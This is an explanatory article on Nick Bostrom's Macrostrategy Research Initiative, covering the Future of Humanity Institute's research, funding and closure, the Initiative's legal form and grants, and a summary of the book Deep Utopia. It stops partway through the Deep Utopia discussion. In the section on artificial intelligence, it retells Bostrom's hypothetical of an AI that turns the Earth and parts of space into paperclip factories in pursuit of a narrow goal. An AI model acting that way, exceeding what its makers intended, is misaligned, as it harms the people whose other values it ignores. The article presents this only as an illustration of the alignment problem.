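# The Macrostrategy Research Initiative: Nick Bostrom's work after the Future of Humanity Institute

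## The Future of Humanity Institute and the study of macrostrategy, 2005 to 2024

The Macrostrategy Research Initiative is a small nonprofit through which the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked since the University of Oxford closed his previous research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, in April 2024. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and proposed the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. He directed the Institute for all nineteen years of its existence. Macrostrategy took shape as a field there, along with much of the vocabulary that Bostrom still uses.

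*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the Institute's final report, is the fullest account of those years. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, worked there from January 2006 until it closed. He calls the report an oral history and warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased.

### What macrostrategy studies

Bostrom, as quoted by Sandberg, defines macrostrategy as the study of how what people do now may shape humanity's long-term future. A typical question is whether faster economic growth makes human extinction more or less likely. Growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, but a richer society can also spend more on safety, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an intern at the Institute, and Philip Trammell built economic models of how growth and risk interact.

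Researchers in the field assume that such distant effects can be studied with some rigour, and that the answers can change what somebody does today. Both assumptions are uncertain, and Sandberg lists testing them among the Institute's long-term aims. He also notes that the word "macrostrategy" only came into use in the Institute's later years.

Much of the work was a search for crucial considerations, meaning those that radically change the expected value of different courses of action. The stock example is a hiker who discovers that she has been holding the map upside down. A small correction to her route won't help, because all her progress so far has taken her the wrong way. A moral example would be discovering that a large group of beings whom everyone had ignored matters a great deal. Nobody can tell in advance which subject will turn up such a consideration, which partly explains why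 the Institute's list of topics looks so scattered.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that never fell, even though people would survive it. Researchers at the Institute tried to quantify such risks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to set an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. They reasoned that a species that has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for as long as ours has is unlikely to face a high chance of dying from them in any given century. But nobody could observe a history in which humans had died out, so our survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom, Sandberg and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had named this bias the "anthropic shadow", and the later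 estimate drew on that work. Sandberg thinks the estimate makes a strong case that most existential risk now comes from human activity.

A second result concerns the calculations themselves. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand pointed out that when someone claims a disaster is extremely improbable, the chance that the claim rests on a mistake can exceed the probability claimed. If X is the disaster and A stands for "the argument is sound", then

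P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

In an invented example, a physicist calculates a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle collider will destroy the planet, and one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error. If the true chance in the faulty cases were one in ten thousand, errors would add one in ten million to the total risk, a hundred times the physicist's figure. The three applied this reasoning to published safety analyses of particle accelerators and found them somewhat flawed.

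Longtermism is the ethical view that safeguarding the wellbeing of future people matters as much as safeguarding that of people alive now. On this view, a waste dump that will poison a village in two thousand years is as bad as one that will poison a village of the same size next year, other things equal. The view makes existential risk seem very important because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" is an early source for that argument. But someone with no interest in future generations can still care about existential risk, for example because they don't want to die in a pandemic.

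### Artificial intelligence and the other research lines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work that humans can do. A single program could draft a contract, find a bug in software and plan a chemistry experiment about as well as a competent professional in each job. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. It would surpass even the best physicists, negotiators and chip designers at their own work. A chess engine doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it excels only at chess.

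Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what its makers actually want. Bostrom's best-known illustration, retold by the journalist Tom Ough in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), is an AI tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output. If the system can improve itself to serve that goal, it ends up turning first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It does this without malice, because nobody included anything else that people care about in its goal.

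In its early years the Institute mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, largely because the European Union was paying for a project on it from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg says that interest shifted to catastrophic risk and AI around 2010, because the likely impact of enhancement over the coming years looked minor by comparison. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. The Institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme on AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that should guide the technology. It became the Institute's largest team.

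In an early governance paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI projects that must trade safety against speed. If the winner takes everything, each team has a reason to cut precautions, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. This incentive shows why researchers came to think that a technical fix would not be enough.

A related problem, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas called the unilateralist's curse, can arise without a race. Suppose ten laboratories each hold the recipe for a dangerous virus, and publication by any one of them would do harm. Each laboratory judges independently and in good faith, and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and it rises as more laboratories are added. The three proposed a norm of deferring to the group or,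 preferably, institutions that let the group decide together.

In some of the institute's stranger work, Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler studied the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many stars shows no sign of alien civilizations. They argued that we are so uncertain about the origin of life and intelligence that a nearly empty universe is quite plausible, even to someone who starts out optimistic about how common life is. Bostrom and Shulman wrote on digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulated brains that might have moral claims of their own. One worry was that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which would benefit from resources far more than any human does and so might have a claim on a very large share of them. A biosecurity team studied engineered pathogens and then, from early 2020, Covid-19.

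Opinions differ on the quality of the Institute's work. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of it was poor and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She objects that the Institute sorted dangers into separate categories (AI, pandemics, climate) when it should have studied the actors and institutions that raise risk in general. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, doubted paperclip-style forecasts because AI seemed to him to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that takes over. He nonetheless credited Bostrom and his colleagues with backing up their fame with serious research.

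### Staff and money

The Institute existed because James Martin, an information-technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of that gift paid for a few people at the Institute for three years. The Institute belonged to both the Faculty of Philosophy and the new interdisciplinary school that Martin had endowed. The Institute started with three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, its director.

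Sandberg lists the grants by funder:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
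| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Sandberg gives no annual income, so the Institute's yearly budget at its peak remains an open question. The grants in the first four rows total about £4.2 million over roughly a decade, and the last grant alone was more than three times that. *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, also mentions a £1 million donation from Elon Musk in 2015. Sandberg lists nothing under Musk's name, but the money may be part of the Future of Life Institute's funding round that year.

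The 2018 grant came from a foundation inspired by effective altruism, a movement that Ord helped to found and that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna finance the foundation. The donation behind the grant was at the time the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Much of it remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped it.

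At its peak, just before the pandemic, the Institute had around 40 staff, besides interns, summer fellows and visitors. According to Ough's magazine history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, it was by then bigger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

### The closure

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement (2024), the faculty froze the Institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The Institute closed on 16 April 2024.

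This account of the period between those dates draws on interviews. Dafoe's governance team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Institute's programme for young researchers, resigned. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Looking for a solution, senior staff discussed handing management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and moving to the Faculty of Physics, but none of these happened. In March 2024 an IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, that the Institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

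### Why it closed

Bostrom blames the administration. Cherwell quotes him on "administrative headwinds" and a "pressure to conform", and Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant paid into the Institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it, and they jokingly called that amount of work an "Oxford". In a more serious case, Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid forecasting project at the Institute, was offered philanthropic money to extend the forecasts to the whole world before the second wave. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he meant to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

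Oxford has said very little about the closure. Its spokesperson told Cherwell that closing the Institute was a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. The only specific reason on record comes from Bostrom, who says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the Institute, an account Oxford has not contradicted.

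Several insiders put part of the blame on the Institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were petty, such as travelling without risk assessments or forgetting to cancel a guest's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. Cotton-Barratt wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university, and that the Institute suffered for it. Even Sandberg, in a section on failures, concedes that he and his colleagues "did not invest enough in university politics". This testimony deserves weight because it comes from people who liked the Institute and had nothing to gain by criticising it.

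Outside critics have pointed to two scandals instead. In 1996 Bostrom, then 23, sent an email to a transhumanist mailing list claiming that black people are less intelligent than white people. He wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he used a racial slur in describing how others would hear it. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, found the email. When Bostrom learned that it was about to come out, he published it himself on 9 January 2023 with an apology. He wrote that he completely repudiated the email, and he called unequal access to education and health care deeply unfair. He did not say whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, only that the question was outside his expertise, and this did much to prolong the anger. Torres and others took both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay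 behind longtermism. The university suspended Bostrom and opened an inquiry. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted the apology as sincere.

The other scandal was the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's business empire in late 2022. Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had been planning large donations to longtermist causes, and Institute staff had travelled back and forth to his base in the Bahamas that summer. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity*, a hostile obituary, speculates that his disgrace may have affected Oxford's attitude.

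The dates are strong evidence that neither scandal was the origin of the closure. The hiring freeze came about two years before either of them, and by the time Bankman-Fried fell, the Institute had already lost its largest team and much of its staff. Even earlier, in 2019, according to Ough, staff brainstormed what might destroy the Institute, and many named some version of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

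The scandals may still have hastened the Institute's closure. During the inquiry, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues, and the university would discuss the Institute's future only with him, as its director, so for months nobody could negotiate a rescue. The decision on contracts came within months of his return. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played a part and was told it had not, but this is only his account of a private conversation, so it isn't conclusive.

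The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, also studied big questions about the future, had equally close ties to effective altruism, and was still operating when Ough wrote his chapter in 2025. So neither the faculty's rules nor the link to the movement was enough by itself to close the Future of Humanity Institute. Ough argues that the Global Priorities Institute lasted longer because it was more "academically legible", which in practice means that it produced the kind of work philosophers recognize. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, said the faculty judged work by peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the Institute looked for ideas that might improve the world.

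The best-supported explanation is therefore a long administrative conflict, which was well advanced before the scandals and which the Institute made worse by neglecting the relationship. How to divide the blame is much less certain, because nearly all the witnesses come from the Institute's side. Several staff said relations soured under Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018. He declined to comment, and Oxford's public statements do not explain why the faculty imposed the freeze.

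### What the university supplied

Despite the complaints, Oxford gave Bostrom's group things that a small organization would struggle to provide for itself, starting with salaried jobs at a leading university. Researchers had no teaching duties and were usually on contracts of two or three years. But the Institute had to follow Oxford's pay scales and include outside academics on its appointment panels, and it found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy. About 30 percent of the people it hired were offered an extension when their first contract ended.

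From 2018 the Institute paid scholarships to doctoral students at Oxford, in fields from law and engineering to clinical medicine and zoology, and involved them in its research. The Research Scholars Programme, which began the same year, gave young researchers two years to explore. Several people from the Institute went on to senior positions elsewhere, including Jan Leike, who later became head of alignment at OpenAI.

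The standing that Oxford gave the Institute is harder to measure. In a 2018 poem about the Institute, Bostrom joked that "our spandex costumes blend in with the scholarly gowns". Eight of the Institute's people received invitations to present to the UK parliament, and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in 2015. It is unclear how much Oxford's name helped create these opportunities, but the staff valued it enough to be reluctant to leave the university when leaving might have saved the Institute.

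Most of the grievances came from administration. The university received the grants, issued the contracts, and provided the computers. The Institute's own operations staff also did a great deal of administrative work, and one of them worked days of up to 22 hours. When she left in 2022, the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. That year the Institute also lost the ability to update its website.

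## Founding the Initiative: legal form, people and money

Bostrom's new organization was registered as a company about eight months before Oxford closed the Institute. Its entry in the official register of British companies, Companies House's *MACROSTRATEGY RESEARCH INITIATIVE LIMITED*, gives the company number as 15054502 and lists one officer, Tobias Newberry, who became its director on 7 August 2023. A British company must have a director from its first day, and no officer has resigned from this one, so it was almost certainly formed on that date.

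Bostrom's own post there began later. Bostrom, in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates it from 2024, the year his Oxford professorship ended.

### What the early registration shows

Newberry became director before the faculty decided to let the staff's contracts run out, so somebody close to Bostrom was already preparing a base outside Oxford. Senior staff had been discussing whether to leave the university.

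Registering a company in Britain then cost £12 online and usually took about a day, so people did it as a precaution, or long before they had settled on a plan. The registration doesn't show that the company had any money or staff in 2023, or that Bostrom expected the Institute to close. It also doesn't show that he had given up on the Institute while still running it, because a director who couldn't hire or raise funds had good reason to arrange a fallback, even if he hoped never to use it.

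### Legal form

The Initiative is probably a company limited by guarantee, because Bostrom calls it a nonprofit on his homepage and British nonprofits usually choose that form. A guarantee company has no shareholders. Its members each promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. The other common form is a company limited by shares, whose shareholders own the business and can normally take its profits. Both forms can have "Limited" in their names, which means that members aren't personally liable for all the company's debts, so the name doesn't show whether the Initiative is a nonprofit.

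A nonprofit is not necessarily a charity. In England, a charity must exist only for purposes that the law counts as charitable and must serve the public, while other nonprofits can simply have a rule against paying out their profits. The Initiative has only one director, which is weak evidence that it isn't a registered charity. The directors of a charitable company are its trustees, and the regulator advises charities to have at least three but doesn't require it.

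Bostrom and his funders have not published the Initiative's number of employees or its reserves. The company's annual accounts are the natural place to look for both, but they may not show much about its finances, since small British companies have been allowed to file a balance sheet without a statement of income and spending. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on one day of the year, but doesn't identify donors or individual salaries.

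### The people

Only two named people are publicly tied to the Initiative. Newberry spent some years at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute before becoming the company's director. Companies House records his occupation as "Chief Of Staff", a title usually held by someone who runs the office of one senior person.

Bostrom is the founder but not an officer of the company, so Newberry legally manages it and answers for its filings. A company's members can normally appoint and dismiss its directors, but a list of officers doesn't include members, so Bostrom may have complete control as a member or no formal power at all.

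Bostrom's CV and an August 2026 copy of his homepage give his title as "Founder and Principal Researcher", but *Media resources and contact information*, his page for journalists, gives it as "Director of Research". The two titles probably describe the same job. "Principal Researcher" fits the known facts better, because "Director of Research" suggests a department with researchers to direct, and there is no public sign of one. The title "Director of Research" also does not make him a director in the company-law sense.

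The CV also refers media and most other inquiries to an executive assistant, whom it does not name. The assistant's email address carries Bostrom's name rather than the Initiative's, so it's unclear whether the company or Bostrom himself is the employer. The postal address is that of St Cross College, Oxford, although by the CV's own list of positions his fellowship there ended in 2014. He may still have an informal connection with the college, or the heading may simply be old. (The same CV describes an article from 2019 as forthcoming.)

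No other researcher at the Initiative has turned up, though it may have employees who haven't been announced. Carl Shulman wrote "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" with Bostrom, but co-authorship alone doesn't make him staff, and neither the homepage nor the CV connects him with the Initiative.

The Initiative doesn't seem to have its own website. Bostrom's personal site has his papers, and he tells readers that checking it is the most reliable way to keep up with him. This makes it hard to tell the Initiative's work from Bostrom's own. His CV, for instance, lists "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" as a 2024 working paper without attributing it to any institution.

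### The known grants

Most of the money on record comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. He gives much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where outside evaluators recommend grants to him in yearly rounds. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, reportedly gave the Initiative $150,000 in January 2025 for a year's operating expenses. The evidence for that grant is weaker than for Tallinn's grants, which appear in his fund's announcements.

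| Funding round | Recommended | Paid in advance | Probable total | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | $154,000 | $170,000 | $170,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | The Initiative's company |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2025 | not known | not known | $150,000 | not known |

The first two rows are easy to misread. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives the Initiative's amount as $154,000, followed in parentheses by a "Speculation Grant" of $170,000, an advance that an applicant can get before the evaluators finish. The advance counts towards the recommended amount, and if the advance is larger, the organization keeps the difference. The Initiative therefore got about $170,000 from the 2024 round, not $324,000, the sum of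 the two figures. By the same reasoning, the Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) implies about $80,000 the next year.

Tallinn's two grants come to roughly $250,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund's money brings the known total to about $400,000. The Future of Humanity Institute's largest grant, announced in the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute*, was £13.3 million, more than forty times as much.

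The Initiative has no known grants after the 2025 round. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives September 2026 as the expected publication date for the fund's next main recommendations. It is not known whether they include the Initiative.

### What the evaluators' figures mean

In both rounds, the evaluators recommended less than the Initiative had already received as an advance, so it got no additional money. Whether this means they judged the Initiative poorly depends on how the fund sets the amounts it recommends.

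Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. For example, an evaluator might think that a small institute would spend its first $50,000 on an indispensable manager and the next $50,000 on useful travel, and would leave anything beyond that in the bank. Software allocates the evaluator's share of the budget wherever the next dollar seems most valuable, so the institute's grant stops growing once a dollar would do more good elsewhere, even if the evaluator admires its work. Tallinn enters how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, and the software combines all this into recommended amounts.

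A low figure can therefore mean that the evaluators doubted the work, or that they thought the organization had enough money. In 2024 the main panel of six recommended the whole $154,000. Two smaller panels, which focused on fairness and freedom, recommended nothing, and neither did a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's estimates. The simulated evaluator's zero is weak evidence against the Initiative, because it also recommended nothing for MATS Research, for which the main panel recommended $639,000.

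The fall in 2025 is harder to dismiss, because the Initiative's recommendation dropped from $154,000 to $60,000 while the total for all applicants rose from about $19 million to $34 million. The main panel contributed $29,000 and the freedom panel $31,000. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Institute's former administrator, sat on the main panel that year, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't publish individual evaluators' estimates, so his opinion of the application is unknown.

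In the same round, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of the Institute's largest team, received a recommendation of $756,000. Most of that was conditional on other donors also giving, and the Centre is a different kind of organization with a much larger staff. If the Initiative had already secured a year's costs from the Long-Term Future Fund, it also needed Tallinn's money less. The figures show that the Initiative wasn't growing quickly on his support, but they are poor evidence about the quality of Bostrom's papers.

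### Receiving money through a sponsor

In 2024 Lightcone Infrastructure, the American nonprofit that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, received the Initiative's grant on its behalf as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts money for a project that cannot easily take it directly.

The donor makes the grant to the sponsor and names the project it should support. The sponsor checks that the planned spending fits its own charitable purposes, records the money, and pays the project's bills or passes the funds on. It often keeps a percentage as a fee, though the terms of Lightcone's arrangement are not public. The main attraction for an American donor is the tax deduction, which normally applies to a gift to a US charity but not to a gift made directly to a small British company. Sponsorship also saves a new organization from building its own system for handling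 grants.

The sponsor stays legally responsible for how the money is spent, so it can refuse a payment. Overseeing spending was also one of Oxford's jobs at the Institute, and it caused many of the staff's complaints. However, a sponsor doesn't hire or house the project's researchers, and a project that dislikes its sponsor can look for another. There is no sign of a quarrel between the Initiative and Lightcone.

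The Initiative already had a legal form when it used a sponsor in 2024, since the British company was by then about a year old. It may have used the sponsor for tax reasons, or because the company wasn't yet ready to receive large grants. By 2025 the recipient was "Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited" itself. The fund lists it in a column headed "Receiving Charity", but this doesn't establish that the Initiative is a charity, because the same column includes Augur LLC and Seldon Labs, PBC, whose names mark them as ordinary American business forms.

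### What the budget can buy

At $1.25 to the pound, the Long-Term Future Fund's $150,000 would be £120,000. In a hypothetical budget, one employee on a salary of £60,000 would cost the company about £70,000, including national insurance and a minimum pension contribution. The remaining £50,000 could cover a part-time assistant, an accountant, some travel and perhaps a small fee to an outside researcher, but not a professor's salary as well. Adding Tallinn's $170,000 would roughly double the budget for a year and could cover a second full-time salary, perhaps a third if the pay were modest.

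The known grants are enough to fund a philosopher's time and some help, but far too little for a doctoral scholarship scheme or a biosecurity team. It is not known whether Bostrom draws a salary from the Initiative. If he lives on other income, such as book royalties, the grants would go further. The Initiative may also have unannounced private donors, so the known grants are only a minimum for its income.

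### The stated remit

The Long-Term Future Fund reportedly describes the Initiative as an organization that "facilitates and amplifies Nick Bostrom's work". By this description, its job is to support one author, for example by handling his correspondence and arranging publication. The name suggests something broader, since many people work on macrostrategy and a "research initiative" could include any of them.

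No mission statement from the Initiative has been found that would settle which of these readings is right. Bostrom's homepage has one sentence about the organization, which gives his title and its nonprofit status but not its purpose. He also writes there that he is "mostly thinking about AI-related stuff", but this describes his own interests. Tallinn's two grants don't settle the question either, because both were for "general support", which the Initiative could spend on whatever it judged useful.

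The funder's phrase is therefore the most specific description available. It deserves some weight because a grantmaker has to know what it is paying for, and such summaries often draw on the application. But a one-line summary of a grant for a year's expenses may describe only what the Initiative was doing at the time, and Bostrom could still hire other researchers later. The company's articles of association, its founding rules, could state a wider purpose but don't have to, because since 2009 British law has let a company pursue any lawful purpose unless its articles restrict it.

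## Deep Utopia (2024): meaning and purpose once technology has solved every practical problem

In *Deep Utopia*, published ten years after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people build superintelligence safely, govern it well, and end up in a world where machines do every practical task better than they can. He asks what would then make a human life worth living. He calls this "the problem of utopia" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Deep Utopia*) because it remains once people have solved all the other problems.

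Bostrom wrote the book as the Institute's director, and Ideapress published it on 27 March 2024, about three weeks before the Institute closed. His web page for the book still listed him as director that month. By August, when he discussed the book with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), the programme notes listed him as founder of the Initiative.

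### A week of lectures

The book is written as a week of lectures by a fictional, older Bostrom. Hammerton (2024), reviewing it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes three friends who gatecrash the lectures and argue about them afterwards at the public baths. Students interrupt with objections, the lights fail, and handouts cover technical points, including five pages on whether anyone could edit a new skill directly into a brain. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, reports that a dean cuts off the last lecture before the fictional Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life.

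The fictional Bostrom also assigns readings written by the real Bostrom. One, told in letters, follows a fox and a pig who try to end suffering in their forest and fail. In another, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The trustees can't work out what would benefit an object with no preferences, so they fit it with an AI, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. A character then asks whether the trustees should have agreed if the heater had asked early on to remain a heater. In his *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells both stories and says he could find only the vaguest connection between the fox story and the lectures. The heater story is more clearly relevant, because much of the book concerns beings that technology could improve beyond recognition.

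This form makes it hard to tell which views Bostrom holds. He told Clearer Thinking that the book has no thesis and that he isn't trying to sell utopia, although he is optimistic that a wonderful existence is possible there. Hammerton mostly enjoyed the experiment but thought it only partly successful, and he wished it had a conventional conclusion explaining the purpose of the discussion.

### From technological maturity to a plastic world

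Technological maturity is a state in which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that technology could ever give it. Such a civilization could cure any curable disease, build almost anything that physics allows, and rewrite a brain in fine detail. It would still face physical limits, such as the speed of light. *New Book Summary*, from the website ToSummarise, also mentions limits that come from what people value, such as status. If two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, no amount of growth can satisfy them both.

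Bostrom thinks humanity could in principle get most of the way to technological maturity without advanced AI, by writing separate software for every task. Building one AI that can learn all the tasks seems far easier to him, and he suspects technological maturity could follow fairly soon afterward.

Bostrom distinguishes five kinds of utopia leading up to a world where technology has solved every practical problem, each removing a constraint that the previous one left in place. Raising a child is a useful test of whether people would still have purpose in such a world, because few people think of it as a mere chore.

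In a utopia of better governance and culture, people have roughly the same resources as now but manage them fairly and sensibly. Scarcity, illness and death remain. Parents have good schools and generous leave, but they still have to earn a living and sit up at night with a sick child.

A post-scarcity utopia adds material plenty. Medieval peasants dreamed of one called the Land of Cockaigne, where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese (Cuthbertson, *AI and the meaning of life*). Parents in such a utopia never worry about food or rent, but plenty of work can remain, because somebody may still have to teach the children and treat their ear infections.

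In a post-work utopia, machines do the jobs too. Abundance alone doesn't end work. Almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week, but Bostrom estimates that people work only about a quarter less than they did then. They took most of the productivity gains as extra consumption, much of it to keep up with their neighbours. Employment would end if human labour stopped earning anything. Someone may still want a longer yacht, but they can't earn the money for it if an AI does every job better and more cheaply.

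A few occupations might survive because customers want a human being. Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians in an interview with Johnathan Bi (*Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, 2025). In his review of the book, the writer Calum Chace points out that conscious machines could take even jobs for which customers insist on a conscious worker. Parents in this world could spend all day with their daughter and wouldn't need to prepare her for a career, but she would still need them.

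In a post-instrumental utopia, no human effort, paid or unpaid, serves a practical purpose. A child no longer needs her parents there. A machine could be more patient than any parent, and better at judging when to help her and when to let her struggle. According to a passage that Cuthbertson quotes, you might then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

The last kind is a plastic utopia, in which human nature becomes adjustable. People could alter their bodies, moods, abilities and desires, a power that Bostrom calls autopotency. A father who misses being needed could remove that longing. People could also feel the contentment of having raised a happy family without having raised one, because the feelings that used to reward effort would no longer require it.

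### Losing a job and losing the point of effort

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and considers it a relatively superficial problem. Retired people and children already live without jobs, and many live well. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) uses both groups as models. Bostrom's remedy is a leisure culture, with schools that teach people to appreciate art, nature, games, food and conversation rather than to be useful. Hammerton finds this part persuasive, especially the case studies of historical societies that had something like a leisure culture.

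"Deep redundancy" is the loss of a practical reason for nearly any effort, including what people do in their free time. Hobbies often serve practical ends. Someone may jog to stay fit, lose weight and feel cheerful afterwards. In the post-instrumental world, tiny robots condition her muscles while she sleeps, so she loses the first two reasons. In the plastic world, she can feel cheerful without leaving bed. Any remaining reason to run must lie in the running itself or in something that nobody can obtain for her. The same reasoning applies to shopping, gardening, study and parenthood.

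Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape. Everyone who has ever lived has had to do things to get food, health or company, and nobody knows what a human personality would look like without that pressure.

Bostrom doesn't think the loss would make utopia worse than the present. Ridding people and animals of disease, violence and misery might be reason enough to want it. He sets this benefit aside because hardly anyone disputes it, and asks what positive good would be left.

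### Five defences

His answer has five parts, which he calls rings of defence. Each adds something for a critic who finds the earlier ones too thin.

Bostrom begins with pleasure. A mature technology could supply far greater pleasure with none of the squalor or hangover of drug addiction, which people tend to picture when they dismiss the idea. He told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure is "intellectually uninteresting and trite" but might be the most important single good. He suspects that those who look down on it would change their minds if they tried it. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence that they had been wrong, because a strong enough drug can make almost anyone approve of taking it.

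The next ring is what Bostrom calls the texture of experience, meaning what the pleasure is about. A person can delight in a piece of music, in understanding a proof, or in somebody's kindness. Similarly, in some traditional pictures of heaven, the blessed contemplate God and feel love and happiness as a result. Enhanced minds could have much more of this kind of experience. Alexander imagines utopians with a great critic's sensitivity to literature, or with faculties for enjoying art that no present human could follow.

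Contemplation is still rather passive, so Bostrom adds "autotelic" activity, which people value for its own sake. One example is dancing, which a robot can't do for you even if it dances better than you.

Many activities need an aim, however, and for these Bostrom introduces artificial purpose. A golfer has no practical need to get a ball into eighteen holes, but she adopts the goal because it makes golf possible. Her goal is to get the ball there herself with a club, so a machine that could place it in the holes in seconds still couldn't achieve the goal on her behalf. Climbers who turn down a helicopter ride up a mountain already reason this way. An AI could also design challenges to suit people's enhanced abilities.

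The outermost ring is "sociocultural entanglement", Bostrom's term for purposes that come from ties to other people and to traditions. Suppose Anna cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants her to write a speech for his wedding. A speech from a machine wouldn't satisfy him, however good it was, because he wants her to give it some thought. So Anna has a goal that only she can achieve and that she didn't invent. Traditions can work the same way, since a family that bought robots to perform its rituals would not be keeping those rituals up.

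The defence of parenthood that Bostrom gave Bi rests on these ties. A machine might be a better parent in some respects, but replacing the parent would still lose the value of continuing an existing relationship between two particular people. Even if the child never noticed the exchange, a parent who cares about truth in relationships could count it as a loss. This seems right for a six-year-old but is less clear for a newborn, who has no history with anybody yet and would grow just as attached to the machine. Parenthood also fills only part of a very long life, as Chace notes, and eighteen years would be less than 2 percent of a life that lasted a thousand.

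Bostrom suspects that people have many further reasons for action that they hardly notice today. He calls these quiet values and compares them to stars, which are still there in the daytime but outshone by the sun. Preventing pain and injustice is so urgent now that honouring one's ancestors, or giving one's life a beautiful shape, looks trivial. Once the emergencies were over, it would make sense to care more about such things. The comparison is attractive but has to be taken partly on trust, because the more obscure these values are now, the less anyone can say about how much they would add.

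### Whether an assigned purpose can count

Alexander thinks the proposals become gimmicky at this point. In his example, one person arranges to be miserable unless a friend climbs Everest. The friend now has a real reason to climb, and the first person has done a good deed by providing it. On Clearer Thinking, Bostrom admits that the bare two-person case is "a bit hokey" but thinks subtler versions are common.

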